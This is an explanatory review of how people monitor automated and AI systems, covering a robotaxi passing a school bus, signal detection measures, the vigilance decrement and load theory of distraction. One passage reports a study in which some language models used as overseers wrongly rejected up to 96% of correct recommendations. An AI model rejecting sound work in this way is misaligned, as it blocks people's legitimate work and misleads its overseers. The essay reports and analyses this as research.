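# Distraction, alerts and timely intervention when people monitor automated and AI systems

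## What a monitoring operator does and how detection is measured

Many automated systems still have an operator, a person who watches the system and can step in when something goes wrong. Drivers of partly automated cars, nurses at patient monitors and technicians in control rooms all do this, as do a growing number of people who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own). Watching a stream of events for the rare ones that call for action is called a monitoring task. Machines often help by issuing alerts, which are signals meant to draw the operator's attention to something. Irrelevant information often distracts operators from the events that matter, and alerts often come so frequently that people stop paying attention to them, or too late for anyone to act on them.

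Shortly before eight in the morning on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped for it, as state law requires. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes what happened next in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The robotaxi sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

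### From cue to intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop. The operator monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, then checks the effect of the intervention and begins again. Monitoring requires that the relevant cues are available and that the operator detects them and interprets them correctly. To intervene successfully, the operator needs the authority and skill to act, and the action must still be feasible.

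In Austin, the cues were the bus's flashing lights and stop arms. They may not have reached the agent's screen in a usable form. The agent may also have overlooked them, or seen them but thought the signals were inactive, perhaps because other cars were still driving past the bus. NTSB had not determined the cause when it published. Another possible cause is a slow connection, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on remote assistance at seven companies. That seems unlikely here, because Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay for its US centers at about 150 milliseconds, and four other cars had time to pass the bus between the robotaxi's stop and the agent's answer.

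How much an operator knows at the start depends on the mode of work. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of robot operators, distinguishes continuous monitoring, in which a person watches camera feeds for long stretches, from management by exception, in which the person responds to alerts. Waymo uses management by exception, with agents who answer requests from the cars but do not follow any car continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

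The difference affects situation awareness, which *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) defines by three levels: perceiving the critical elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Someone who has followed the car down the street has had time to build all three, while an agent who opens a request has to build them from nothing as the car waits. But the agent who works by exception does not have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. People are poor at that, and their detection tends to fall as a watch goes on.

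### The two roles of a machine

In a monitoring task, a machine can be the system the operator watches or the source of alerts. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, the watched system is an AI tool that reads head scans for bleeding, and the alerts come from separate oversight software that flags possible misdiagnoses for a senior radiologist. If the AI tool fails, the oversight software may still catch the error, provided it does not depend on the same faulty reading.

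The Austin robotaxi both drove and determined when a person should look. In this arrangement, the agent receives a question only when the system registers doubt. If the car had wrongly classified the bus as parked with high confidence, it would have sent no question. On January 12 it did stop and send the right question, but the agent gave the wrong answer. Waymo describes agents' replies as advice that the driving system can reject, but in this instance the system acted on the reply.

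Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) make a finer distinction, sorting the functions a machine can take over into four types: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and action, and carrying out that action. A smoke detector performs the first and a little of the second. The robotaxi performs all four but relies on a person for one piece of the analysis. "A human in the loop" can therefore describe very different jobs, and the Austin agent had the narrow job of making one judgment about one scene.

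### Two distributions and four outcomes

Questionnaires are one way to measure how well people monitor. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used two standard ones, for situation awareness and workload, with people who watched autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for rare hazards. Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload when monitoring the aerial vehicles. Touch signals, with or without a visual display, improved reported awareness over the visual display alone and did not increase reported workload. These ratings are useful to designers, but an operator can feel well informed and still miss a hazard, so a study of detection also has to count the hazards people caught and missed.

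Signal detection theory is the usual tool for that. It applies wherever someone must sort events into two kinds on imperfect evidence, and it begins with four possible outcomes:

| | Operator reports a problem | Operator reports no problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Real problem** | Hit | Miss |
| **Harmless event** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

If a bus with active signals counts as the problem to detect, the agent's "No" was a miss. A single miss is very little evidence of how good the agents are. Measuring that requires the hit rate H, the share of real problems that operators report, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless events that they report as problems. Outsiders cannot calculate either rate for robotaxi assistance. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned declined to disclose even how often their remote staff step in.

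The theory assumes that each event gives the operator some amount of evidence that a problem is present. Real problems give more evidence on average than harmless events, but the amount varies for both. Low sun on a parked bus can make its lamps look lit, and a dirty camera can hide lamps that are flashing. The harmless events form a bell curve when plotted by strength of evidence, and the real problems form a second, overlapping bell curve further to the right. The operator sets a criterion on this scale and reports a problem whenever the evidence exceeds it. H is the share of the area under the right-hand curve that lies to the right of the criterion, and F is the corresponding share for the left-hand curve.

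Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 0 and 2. With the criterion at 0.5, the hit rate (H) is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate (F) is 30.85%. Moving the criterion to the right lowers both rates and moving it to the left raises both, so hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves overlap less.

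Two numbers summarize the picture:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is sensitivity, the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the operator cannot tell problems from harmless events. The second measure, c, is the response criterion, measured from the point where the curves cross. A positive c means the operator reports a problem only on strong evidence, and a negative c means the operator will report one on weak evidence.

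For example, an operator might catch 80% of real problems and raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless events. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and c is −½(0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.22. This operator distinguishes real problems from harmless events fairly well, with a slight bias towards not raising an alarm.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts a 1961 symposium at which this distinction, then new, had to be explained. A participant described observers who, with practice, made more correct detections and fewer false ones, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed and drew the two curves on the blackboard. A stricter criterion would have reduced correct detections as well as false ones, so the improvement in both meant that the curves had moved apart.

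### Why a falling hit rate is ambiguous

Suppose that the operator in the example now catches only 60% of real problems. At least three different changes could produce that figure:

| What has changed | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Operator demands more evidence | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2.12 | 0.81 |
| Operator sees less well | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
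| Operator is not looking a quarter of the time | 0.60 | 0.075 | 1.69 | 0.59 |

In the second row, the operator has become more reluctant to report. The evidence is as good as before, and false alarms fall along with hits. In the third row, the criterion is in the same place relative to the crossing point, but the curves have moved closer together, perhaps because of glare or a worse display, and false alarms more than double. Hits drop from 80% to 60% in both rows, so someone who recorded only hits could not tell the two cases apart.

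The two problems need different remedies. An operator who has only become reluctant to report can recover the lost hits by reporting more readily, with false alarms returning to the earlier rate of 10%. If the operator with the weaker d′ of 0.95 reports more readily to get back to 80% hits, the false-alarm rate rises to about 46%. That operator needs clearer evidence, because encouragement to report more would mostly produce false alarms.

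The last row raises a difficulty for the theory. Klein and Feltmate point out that an operator who looks away, dozes or daydreams makes fewer responses of every kind, and that in the data this is hard to tell from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The calculation supports their point. The operator in that row performs exactly as well as at the start whenever looking at the display, yet d′ falls and c rises. Because the two measures describe the whole watch, they cannot by themselves show whether the operator saw badly throughout or saw nothing for part of it. A researcher needs other evidence, such as eye tracking, to find out.

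Very low false-alarm rates, which are common in monitoring because most events are plainly harmless, also make it hard to tell a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that false alarms should rise when sensitivity falls and fall when the criterion tightens. If there are almost none to begin with, they can hardly fall. Suppose an operator catches 16 of 20 problems early in a shift and 12 of 20 later, with no false alarms among 200 harmless events in either period. Because z(0) is minus infinity, researchers commonly add half a count to the hits and to the false alarms, and one to each total. With that correction, d′ drops from 3.60 to 3.05 and c rises from 1.01 to 1.28, although the only change in the data is that the operator caught four fewer problems.

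The formulas also assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect. When it is false, d′ changes with the criterion even if the operator's ability to detect signals stays the same. Researchers can test the assumption by asking people to rate their confidence, but not from yes-or-no answers alone.

Like a person, a machine that issues alerts has some ability to tell problems from harmless events (its sensitivity) and some level of evidence at which it responds (its criterion, or alert threshold). *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the human and the warning system a sensitivity and a criterion each. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same analysis to people who check AI outputs for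 inaccuracy and unfairness. I think unfairness is harder to score, because counting hits requires agreement on which outputs were unfair.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as overseers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, and the evidence of the error was always visible to them. The experimenters varied how much detail each recommendation included about the recommender's own checks. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But the most susceptible model wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations when they included no account of the checks and 96% when the account was most elaborate. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and rejection rates for two Claude models barely changed.

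Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the criterion towards rejection, which is probably part of the explanation. But their hit rate had no room to rise, so the result is ambiguous, as it was with the missing false alarms. The figures would be much the same if correct work had come to look more like flawed work. When the evidence had no label showing which restaurant it described, the missing label was a reason given for about 60% of the false alarms. That seems to reflect trouble telling good work from bad more than a strict standard. Adding labels removed that complaint, but some of the unwarranted rejections remained.

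Distraction may make the evidence less clear to the operator, change how much evidence they require before responding, or take their attention off the display altogether. Deciding when the machine should issue an alert involves a trade-off, because a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one produces misses or delay.

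## How detection declines during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He copied the operators' working conditions in a laboratory and replaced the radar's sweep with a clock hand, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that people watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step each second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements.

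Mackworth published the results in 1948. His observers missed more skips as the watch went on, and most of the decline came early. Hemmerich and colleagues place the steep drop within the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and Shalev places it just afterwards, but both report that detection changed much less after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It is usually partial. In three early curves that Klein and Feltmate reproduce, from laboratories that showed about 30 signals an hour, detection fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points over the watch.

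Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Klein and Feltmate report that feedback on performance or a telephone call could also reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. However, according to Shalev, the single telephone message, which came after an hour, also encouraged people to try harder, so either the interruption or the encouragement could have helped. Waiting for the message had also lowered performance across the watch. Other observers had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and were told to be on high alert and expect more signals then. Their performance did not change. This suggests that the interruption probably produced the benefit, although one phone call is not enough to prove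 it.

### Criterion, sensitivity or lapses

An observer might miss more skips because of a stricter response criterion, lower sensitivity, or lapses. Lapses are periods when the observer is not attending to the display and any response is a guess.

Researchers proposed three explanations for the decline in 1963. As Klein and Feltmate recount, Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, though detections in their own experiment did not fall. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that occasionally paused and found that sensitivity (d′) fell as the watch went on. Jerison and Pickett thought the important decision was whether to attend to the display.

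Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that whether sensitivity declines depends on the task. He played people 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In one task the target was a tone inside a burst of noise, so listeners could judge each sound on its own. In the other, every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder, so listeners had to compare each tone with a standard they remembered. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, which suggests that listeners adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target. Sensitivity declined only when they had to compare from memory at the faster rate.

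Parasuraman's rule turned out to be too narrow. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. The average effect size, which measures the fall relative to the variability of the scores, was 0.71. The rule predicts no loss in slow, sensory tasks that require no comparison from memory, but the average effect size in the seven conditions with such tasks was 0.91.

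But lapses of attention can lower measured sensitivity even when people see as well as before. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* followed people through a 40-minute watch. Between the first and last ten minutes, average sensitivity (d′) fell from 3.88 to 3.22, and c, which measures reluctance to respond, rose from 0.22 to 0.43. Lapses alone could produce nearly the same changes. The opening scores correspond to about 96% hits and 1.5% false alarms. If an observer with those scores stops attending and responding 8% of the time but is otherwise unchanged, d′ becomes 3.37 and c becomes 0.51, both within one standard error of the figures for the last ten minutes.

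Thomson, Besner and Smilek raised a different objection in 2016, arguing that a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity when false alarms are already scarce. In their experiment, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included lures, which were names of animals without four legs. The lures were as common as the targets and easier to mistake for them than the remaining words were. Sensitivity declined when the researchers calculated it over all the words, but it held steady when they used only the targets and lures, even though the criterion still became stricter.

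Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, disputed the argument on theoretical and methodological grounds. Klein and Feltmate agree with them on one point, that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the earlier literature. The lure experiment shows that the artifact can occur, but not that every sensitivity loss in those 138 conditions was an artifact.

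### Reading the cause from a curve

Hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, too few to estimate a criterion, a sensitivity and a lapse rate separately. Researchers can get more information by varying the strength of the signal. They might show two dots on each trial, vary the gap between them, and ask people to respond when the gap exceeds a set standard. The share of "yes" responses, plotted against the size of the gap, forms an S-shaped psychometric curve. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* gives a common formula for it, which can be written as:

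P(yes) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) Φ((x − μ)/σ)

Here x is the strength of the signal and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. A stricter criterion raises the cutoff μ, which shifts the curve to the right. A larger σ makes the curve less steep, which means lower sensitivity. The curve levels off at γ at the lower end and at 1 − λ at the upper end, which is below 100% if an observer sometimes fails to respond even to an enormous gap.

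The table gives "yes" rates for an imaginary observer. It measures gaps from the standard, in units of the observer's initial σ.

| What has changed | Gap 1 unit below the standard | Gap 1 unit above | Gap 5 units above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Cutoff half a unit stricter | 7% | 69% | 100% |
| σ twice as large | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| No attention and no response on 18% of trials | 13% | 69% | 82% |

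All three changes cut detection of the slightly wide gap from 84% to 69%, but their effects differ in the other two columns. Only the loss of sensitivity raises the rate of "yes" responses to gaps below the standard, and only lapses cause many misses when the gap is very wide.

The method works only with strong signals. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only where the curve has levelled off, because poor sensitivity can also cause errors on an experiment's easiest items. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* adds that biases carried over from earlier trials can look like lapses in a fitted curve. An estimated lapse rate may therefore include some errors that people made while paying attention.

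In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) had 99 young adults do the dot task for 20 minutes and compared the first four minutes with the last four. Their conference paper, *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (2020), explains that four minutes of one person's responses are not enough to fit a reliable curve. They therefore used a statistical model that combined data across people. They found evidence for all three causes: a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses.

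The sensitivity loss has proved hard to reproduce. In *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023) ran a similar dot task online with samples of 102 and 192 people. They found decisive evidence of a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity. People also became less likely to guess "yes" during lapses. In a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) also attributed most of the decline to the criterion and lapses.

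Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, reanalyzed data from 553 people who had watched for an arrow slightly out of its usual position. The response criterion and the lapse rate changed during the watch, but sensitivity did not. An earlier analysis of the same data, using a conventional measure, had found a highly significant loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate note that when the researchers fitted curves, they found evidence for lapses instead.

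Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that people in the 2021 experiment may have gradually forgotten the standard gap while their eyesight stayed as good as before. That is plausible and fits Parasuraman's experiment with tones. But people in the 2023 dot task also had to compare each gap with a standard, and they showed no clear loss of sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* is even harder to reconcile with a general loss of sensitivity. Its 356 participants judged gaps through moving visual noise at 40 trials a minute, conditions designed to encourage such a loss, but the results were decisive evidence against one. A reanalysis of data from an earlier study also traced an apparent sensitivity loss to a poorly specified model.

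Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured decline in sensitivity can be an artifact, but that this doesn't justify ruling out sensitivity loss in every vigilance task. They want researchers to re-examine which tasks produce it, using methods that avoid such artifacts. This seems right, since much of the curve-fitting evidence comes from one circle of researchers and from short watches in which people monitored dots. But sensitivity loss now has less support than a stricter criterion or lapses as an explanation for a typical decline.

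The decline may be smaller when operators monitor numbers or text, as many do. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Four three-digit readings of network activity appeared every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, but both varied enough that people had to roughly average all four to judge well. Among the 180 people in the analysis, the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes.

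The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, and the share of lapses in which people guessed "malicious" fell from 70% to 56%. At those averages, people would answer "yes" to the most obvious attack about 98.5% of the time at first and 97% later, so lapses would rarely have caused them to miss it. People also became better at averaging the readings, which offset some of the loss, and their criterion did not change. These results call for some caution because the researchers excluded anyone whose d′ fell below 0.25 in any four-minute block. The rule was meant to remove people who had misunderstood the task, but it may also have removed some who understood it and then stopped paying attention.

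### Exhausted resources or wandering attention

Theories differ on why such an easy job is hard to keep doing. According to resource depletion theory, watching is demanding and uses up a limited supply of mental capacity, which rest restores. According to theories of boredom and mind wandering, the capacity remains but people devote less of it to a dull task. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, group several theories of this second kind as resource-sharing theories. In one version, the observer gives up more the longer they keep watching, because they could be thinking about something more rewarding. In another, executive control weakens and thoughts drift away from the task.

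Depletion theory can explain why people report stress and fatigue after a watch, why harder discriminations often produce steeper declines, and why Mackworth's half-hour break worked. Resource sharing explains more easily than depletion why the telephone call improved performance without any rest, and why rewards for good performance improved vigilance in some experiments. It also readily explains lapses. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out that both theories predict some loss of sensitivity as people give less attention to the task, so the weak evidence for such a loss is a problem for both.

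A stricter criterion can be explained without either theory, because people may simply learn that signals are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which found that observers tend to overestimate the frequency of signals at first, then respond less often until their response rate roughly matches the true signal rate. Someone who does this will miss more signals without necessarily being tired or bored. Several causes probably operate in most watches, in proportions that vary with the task.

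Feedback can help distinguish depletion from sharing. If a watch drains mental capacity, feedback might encourage people to try harder and perform better overall, but their performance should decline just as steeply. If people choose how much attention to give, feedback could also make the decline shallower.

Robison and colleagues tested this in three experiments. A character flashed for 40 milliseconds about once a second against a patterned background, and people pressed a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. One character in six was a zero. After every 90 characters, both groups had a ten-second pause, during which the feedback group saw an accuracy score and the control group saw only a countdown.

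The first experiment had 595 participants and lasted nine minutes. In the control group, d′ fell by 0.60 standard deviations between the first and last blocks. In the feedback group it did not fall, and the difference between the two declines was 0.52. Some of that difference came from an improvement immediately after the first score appeared. Measured from the second block onwards, d′ fell in both groups and the difference shrank to 0.19. The second experiment had 99 participants and lasted 18 minutes. d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and 0.40 with it, a difference of 0.80.

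The third experiment did not reproduce the benefit of feedback. In it, 281 students received feedback throughout the 18 minutes, for the first half only, or not at all. Performance declined in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. These students came from the University of Notre Dame, which is much more selective than the universities in the earlier experiments, and they scored more than a standard deviation higher on reasoning tests. When the researchers added reasoning scores to the analysis, feedback appeared to help mainly people with lower scores. They had not planned this analysis, and the samples may have differed in other ways, so this explanation still needs to be tested directly.

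Robison and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against depletion. The first two experiments support that view, because ten seconds of rest with a score should restore no more capacity than ten seconds with a countdown. But feedback may have kept effort high enough to mask any depletion for a few minutes, as the researchers acknowledge. They also doubt that feedback works mainly by motivating people, since the three groups in the last experiment reported similar motivation. That evidence is weak, because feedback brought no benefit in that experiment for motivation to explain.

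### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the criterion has become too strict, operators need a reason to report weaker evidence. Supervisors can tell them that a miss is worse than a false alarm, or plant test events so that signals seem less rare. Both methods also lead to more false alarms. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which the share of trials with a signal ranged from 2% to 36%. Both hits and false alarms were higher when signals were more common.

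If operators have actually lost sensitivity, the designer needs to change the task itself. The designer could keep an example of normal behavior on the screen, so that operators do not have to remember it, or slow the stream of events. In the 1995 analysis by See and colleagues, the predicted loss of sensitivity for sensory comparisons made from memory rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to an effect size of about 1.0 at the fastest.

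During a lapse, the operator is not taking in the evidence, so a clearer display or a more lenient criterion does not help much. Breaks, shorter shifts and interruptions are more promising. In one early experiment in Klein and Feltmate's review, interrupting observers for 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of responses. A second operator would also help, provided the two do not lapse at the same moments.

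Feedback could address both reluctance and inattention. In the first two experiments by Robison and colleagues, it reduced both the shift towards a stricter criterion and the fall in d′. Feedback is harder to provide outside a laboratory, because someone has to know which events were real problems, and nobody may discover a miss until much later. Planted test events could provide a score because their answers are known, but the score would be too high for an operator who learns to recognize them.

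## How irrelevant stimuli take attention from a task

An operator who is rested and trying hard can still miss an event because something else attracts their attention. When this happens involuntarily, psychologists call it attentional capture. A distractor is a stimulus that is irrelevant to the task, such as a colleague's ringing phone or a news headline that pops up on a screen. A false warning on the operator's own panel is not a distractor in this sense, because the operator has to check it.

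For a long time, laboratory tests of distraction usually used distractors related to the task. For example, a person looking for an X or an N might have to ignore another N nearby. Forster and Lavie (2008), in *Failures to ignore entirely irrelevant distractors*, tested distractors that were entirely unrelated to the task. People searched for a letter in the middle of the screen, and on some trials a cartoon character appeared away from the letters. The character required no response, looked nothing like a letter and never appeared where the target could be. It still slowed people as much as a letter that pointed to the wrong answer, but this slowing disappeared when the search was difficult.

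Irrelevant stimuli slow people down on a task, and this effect is well established. *Irrelevant sights and sounds require spatial suppression* lists many replications, including one with a large sample. According to the review *Distraction and Mind-Wandering Under Load*, even a meaningless colored shape slows people down, though famous characters slow them more. Images that appear on only 10% of trials also cause more slowing than images that appear on half of them, but both have an effect.

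Every trial in these letter searches begins with letters suddenly appearing, so people are already on the lookout for sudden changes, which might be why the cartoon distracts them. In 2011 Forster and Lavie removed this possibility by leaving a grid of letters and digits on the screen while people classified the characters one by one from left to right. A cartoon that appeared briefly still slowed the next two responses in one experiment and the next three in another. This setup is closer to a monitoring task, in which the display stays put and the operator has no reason to look for anything outside it.

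### Load theory and the quiet screen

The slowing disappears in a difficult search, which fits the load theory that Lavie and Tsal proposed in 1994. Psychologists had argued for decades about whether people filter out irrelevant things before or after recognizing them. Lavie and Tsal answered that it depends on perceptual load, which is how much of a person's perceptual capacity the relevant material takes up.

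The theory assumes that perceptual capacity is limited and that people cannot hold any of it in reserve. Relevant items get capacity first, and irrelevant items get whatever remains, which is nothing if the relevant items use it all. Finding an N among a few Os takes little capacity, so plenty is left for a nearby cartoon. Finding an N among Ks, Ms and Ws takes much more, and may leave none for the cartoon.

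Perceiving a distractor does not have to mean acting on it. *Load Theory of Selective Attention and Cognitive Control* (2004) adds a second mechanism, in which working memory (the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about) keeps the task's priorities active and limits interference from distractors that the person has already perceived. In its experiments, high perceptual load reduced interference, but loading working memory or making people coordinate two tasks increased it. The two kinds of load therefore have opposite effects:

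| | Working memory free | Working memory loaded |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy display** | People perceive distractors but can often keep them from affecting the response | People perceive distractors and have trouble keeping them out |
| **Demanding display** | People barely perceive distractors | People barely perceive distractors, so the weaker control matters less |

A quiet monitoring screen belongs in the top row. A technician watching a dozen steady readings at night needs little capacity for them, so the theory predicts that a radio or a chat window will take up the rest. If the technician is also trying to remember two valve numbers and a call to return, the top right-hand cell applies. Distraction should therefore be worst when very little is happening, which is the case for most of a watch for rare events.

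Making a display harder to read should not reduce distraction. In 2003, Lavie and de Fockert degraded the letters in a display until people could barely see the target. Responses became slower and less accurate, but distraction did not decrease, because extra attention could not restore the missing detail. By the same logic, rain on a camera lens would make an operator's job harder without making distractors less disruptive.

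Supporters of load theory have also found exceptions to it. Lavie and two colleagues reported in 2003 that famous faces continued to distract people during a demanding search, but pictures of fruit and musical instruments did not. In a later experiment, instruments did distract expert musicians. An operator's expertise may therefore determine which irrelevant stimuli distract them. For example, a pump engineer might notice an unusual pump noise from the next room even during a busy period.

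### Six experiments without the load effect

Snowden and Gray (2025), in *Reduction in distraction due to perceptual load*, set out to study emotional pictures and needed the standard load effect as a comparison, but they could not produce it. In their first experiment, 39 students looked for a Z or an N in a ring of four letters and pressed the matching key. The other three letters were Os at low load and letters such as K, M and W at high load. Sometimes another letter, which the students had to ignore, appeared in the middle of the ring.

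The irrelevant letter in the center could be a neutral H, the same letter as the target, or the other possible target. Comparing trials with an H to trials with an empty center measures how much the presence of an irrelevant letter impairs performance. Comparing trials with the other possible target to trials with the matching letter measures whether people identified the distractor and whether it influenced their answer. Snowden and Gray divided response times by the proportion of correct answers, so that the measure would still show impairment if a person kept up speed by making more errors.

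Later experiments shortened the display to 200 milliseconds (ms), used rings with six positions, or moved the distractor outside the ring. The table gives the corrected increases in response time in ms.

| Experiment | Neutral letter, low load | Neutral letter, high load | Conflicting letter, low load | Conflicting letter, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Center, display stays on | 56 | 67 | 197 | 202 |
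| 2. Center, 200 ms display | 59 | 42 | 208 | 161 |
| 3. Center, six positions | 2 | 82 | 221 | 175 |
| 4. Outside, display stays on | 22 | 19 | 58 | 72 |
| 5. Outside, 200 ms display | 5 | 21 | 60 | 95 |
| 6. Outside, six positions | −3 | 41 | 15 | 47 |

None of the twelve comparisons showed significantly less distraction at high load than at low load, although load theory predicts a large reduction. In eight of them, distraction was greater at high load. The neutral letter had weaker and less reliable effects outside the ring than in the center, but load made no clear difference in either place.

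The experiments had only 18 to 36 people in each analysis, so they could have missed a modest load effect. The test statistics from the first experiment imply that high load could have reduced the delay caused by the neutral letter by up to about 30 ms, or roughly half, without the researchers detecting it. But the results are hard to reconcile with Forster and Lavie's finding that high load eliminated such delays.

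Snowden and Gray mixed easy and difficult searches at random, unlike many earlier experiments. In 2004, Theeuwes and colleagues found that a distractor interfered with both kinds of search when they were mixed, but had no significant effect on difficult searches when those came in a block of their own. Eayrs and colleagues found in 2024 that high load greatly reduced distraction only if people expected a difficult search and had just done one. People may learn during a run of difficult searches to narrow their attention to the place where the target appears. The protection from distraction would then come from this narrowing, which takes time to develop, and not automatically from a full display.

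Snowden and Gray consider mixed trials the fairer test, because blocks let people adopt a different strategy for each level of load. That is a good reason when testing load theory, but strategies matter as much as capacity for predicting what operators do, and real work often comes in blocks. A controller may well have narrowed their attention an hour into a busy period, but one whose screen suddenly fills up after a quiet hour is more like a participant in the mixed condition and probably has little protection from distraction.

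Adding perceptual load would be a bad remedy for distraction, even if load theory were entirely right. In the first experiment, with no distractor on the screen, people took an average of 613 ms to find the target at low load and 791 ms at high load, so the harder search added an average of 178 ms to every trial. It could have saved at most the delay caused by the neutral letter, about 57 ms (before the correction for errors), and only on trials with that letter.

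### Dilution, and responses that get faster

A difficult search usually takes more effort than an easy one, and the screen also holds more material that resembles the distractor. According to load theory, the extra effort reduces distraction. Tsal and Benoni proposed in 2010 that the extra material reduces it instead. In their dilution account, the surrounding letters compete with the distractor and weaken its effect, however easy the task is.

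Benoni (2025), in *Does the Absence of the Load Effect Imply the Absence of the Dilution Effect?*, describes how to separate the effects of load and dilution. The experimenter shows as many varied letters as in a difficult search but gives the target its own color, so that people find it at once. Distraction shrank or disappeared in this condition, although load theory predicts plenty of it because the task is easy. In several experiments, distraction was lower than in the difficult search, which suggests that having to search increases distraction while the extra letters reduce it.

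If the two effects work in opposite directions, small changes in method could change which one is larger. Lleras, Chu and Buetti repeated Forster and Lavie's procedure in 2017 and obtained the classic result under the original conditions. When they raised the share of trials with a distractor from 20% to 33%, or the display time from 100 to 200 ms, distraction was greater under high load. Snowden and Gray think their results count against dilution as well as load theory, but Benoni's argument applies here. A difficult search can hide dilution by adding distraction of its own, and Snowden and Gray had no easy condition with varied letters, so their experiments are much better evidence against load theory than against dilution.

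A group that includes Greta Manini of the University of Verona found that the classic result can also mislead because the effect of load depends on the kind of distractor. *Distraction vs. Interference* compares fully irrelevant distractors, which share neither features nor location with the target, with potentially relevant ones, which share both. In the first of its four experiments, irrelevant distractors had a larger effect in the easy task, as load theory predicts, but potentially relevant ones had a larger effect in the demanding task. The two kinds still differed when the researchers changed the display time or put easy and demanding trials in separate blocks. The group's earlier series, *Attentional Capture From Inside vs. Outside the Attentional Focus*, had found the same pattern for potentially relevant distractors but no effect of load on irrelevant ones.

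Manini's distinction may explain part of the disagreement. Snowden and Gray's distractors were letters, like the targets, and in three experiments they appeared in the middle of the search area. If the distinction is right, distractors of that kind should interfere at high load. But it can't explain all of the disagreement, because many of the experiments that originally supported load theory also used letters.

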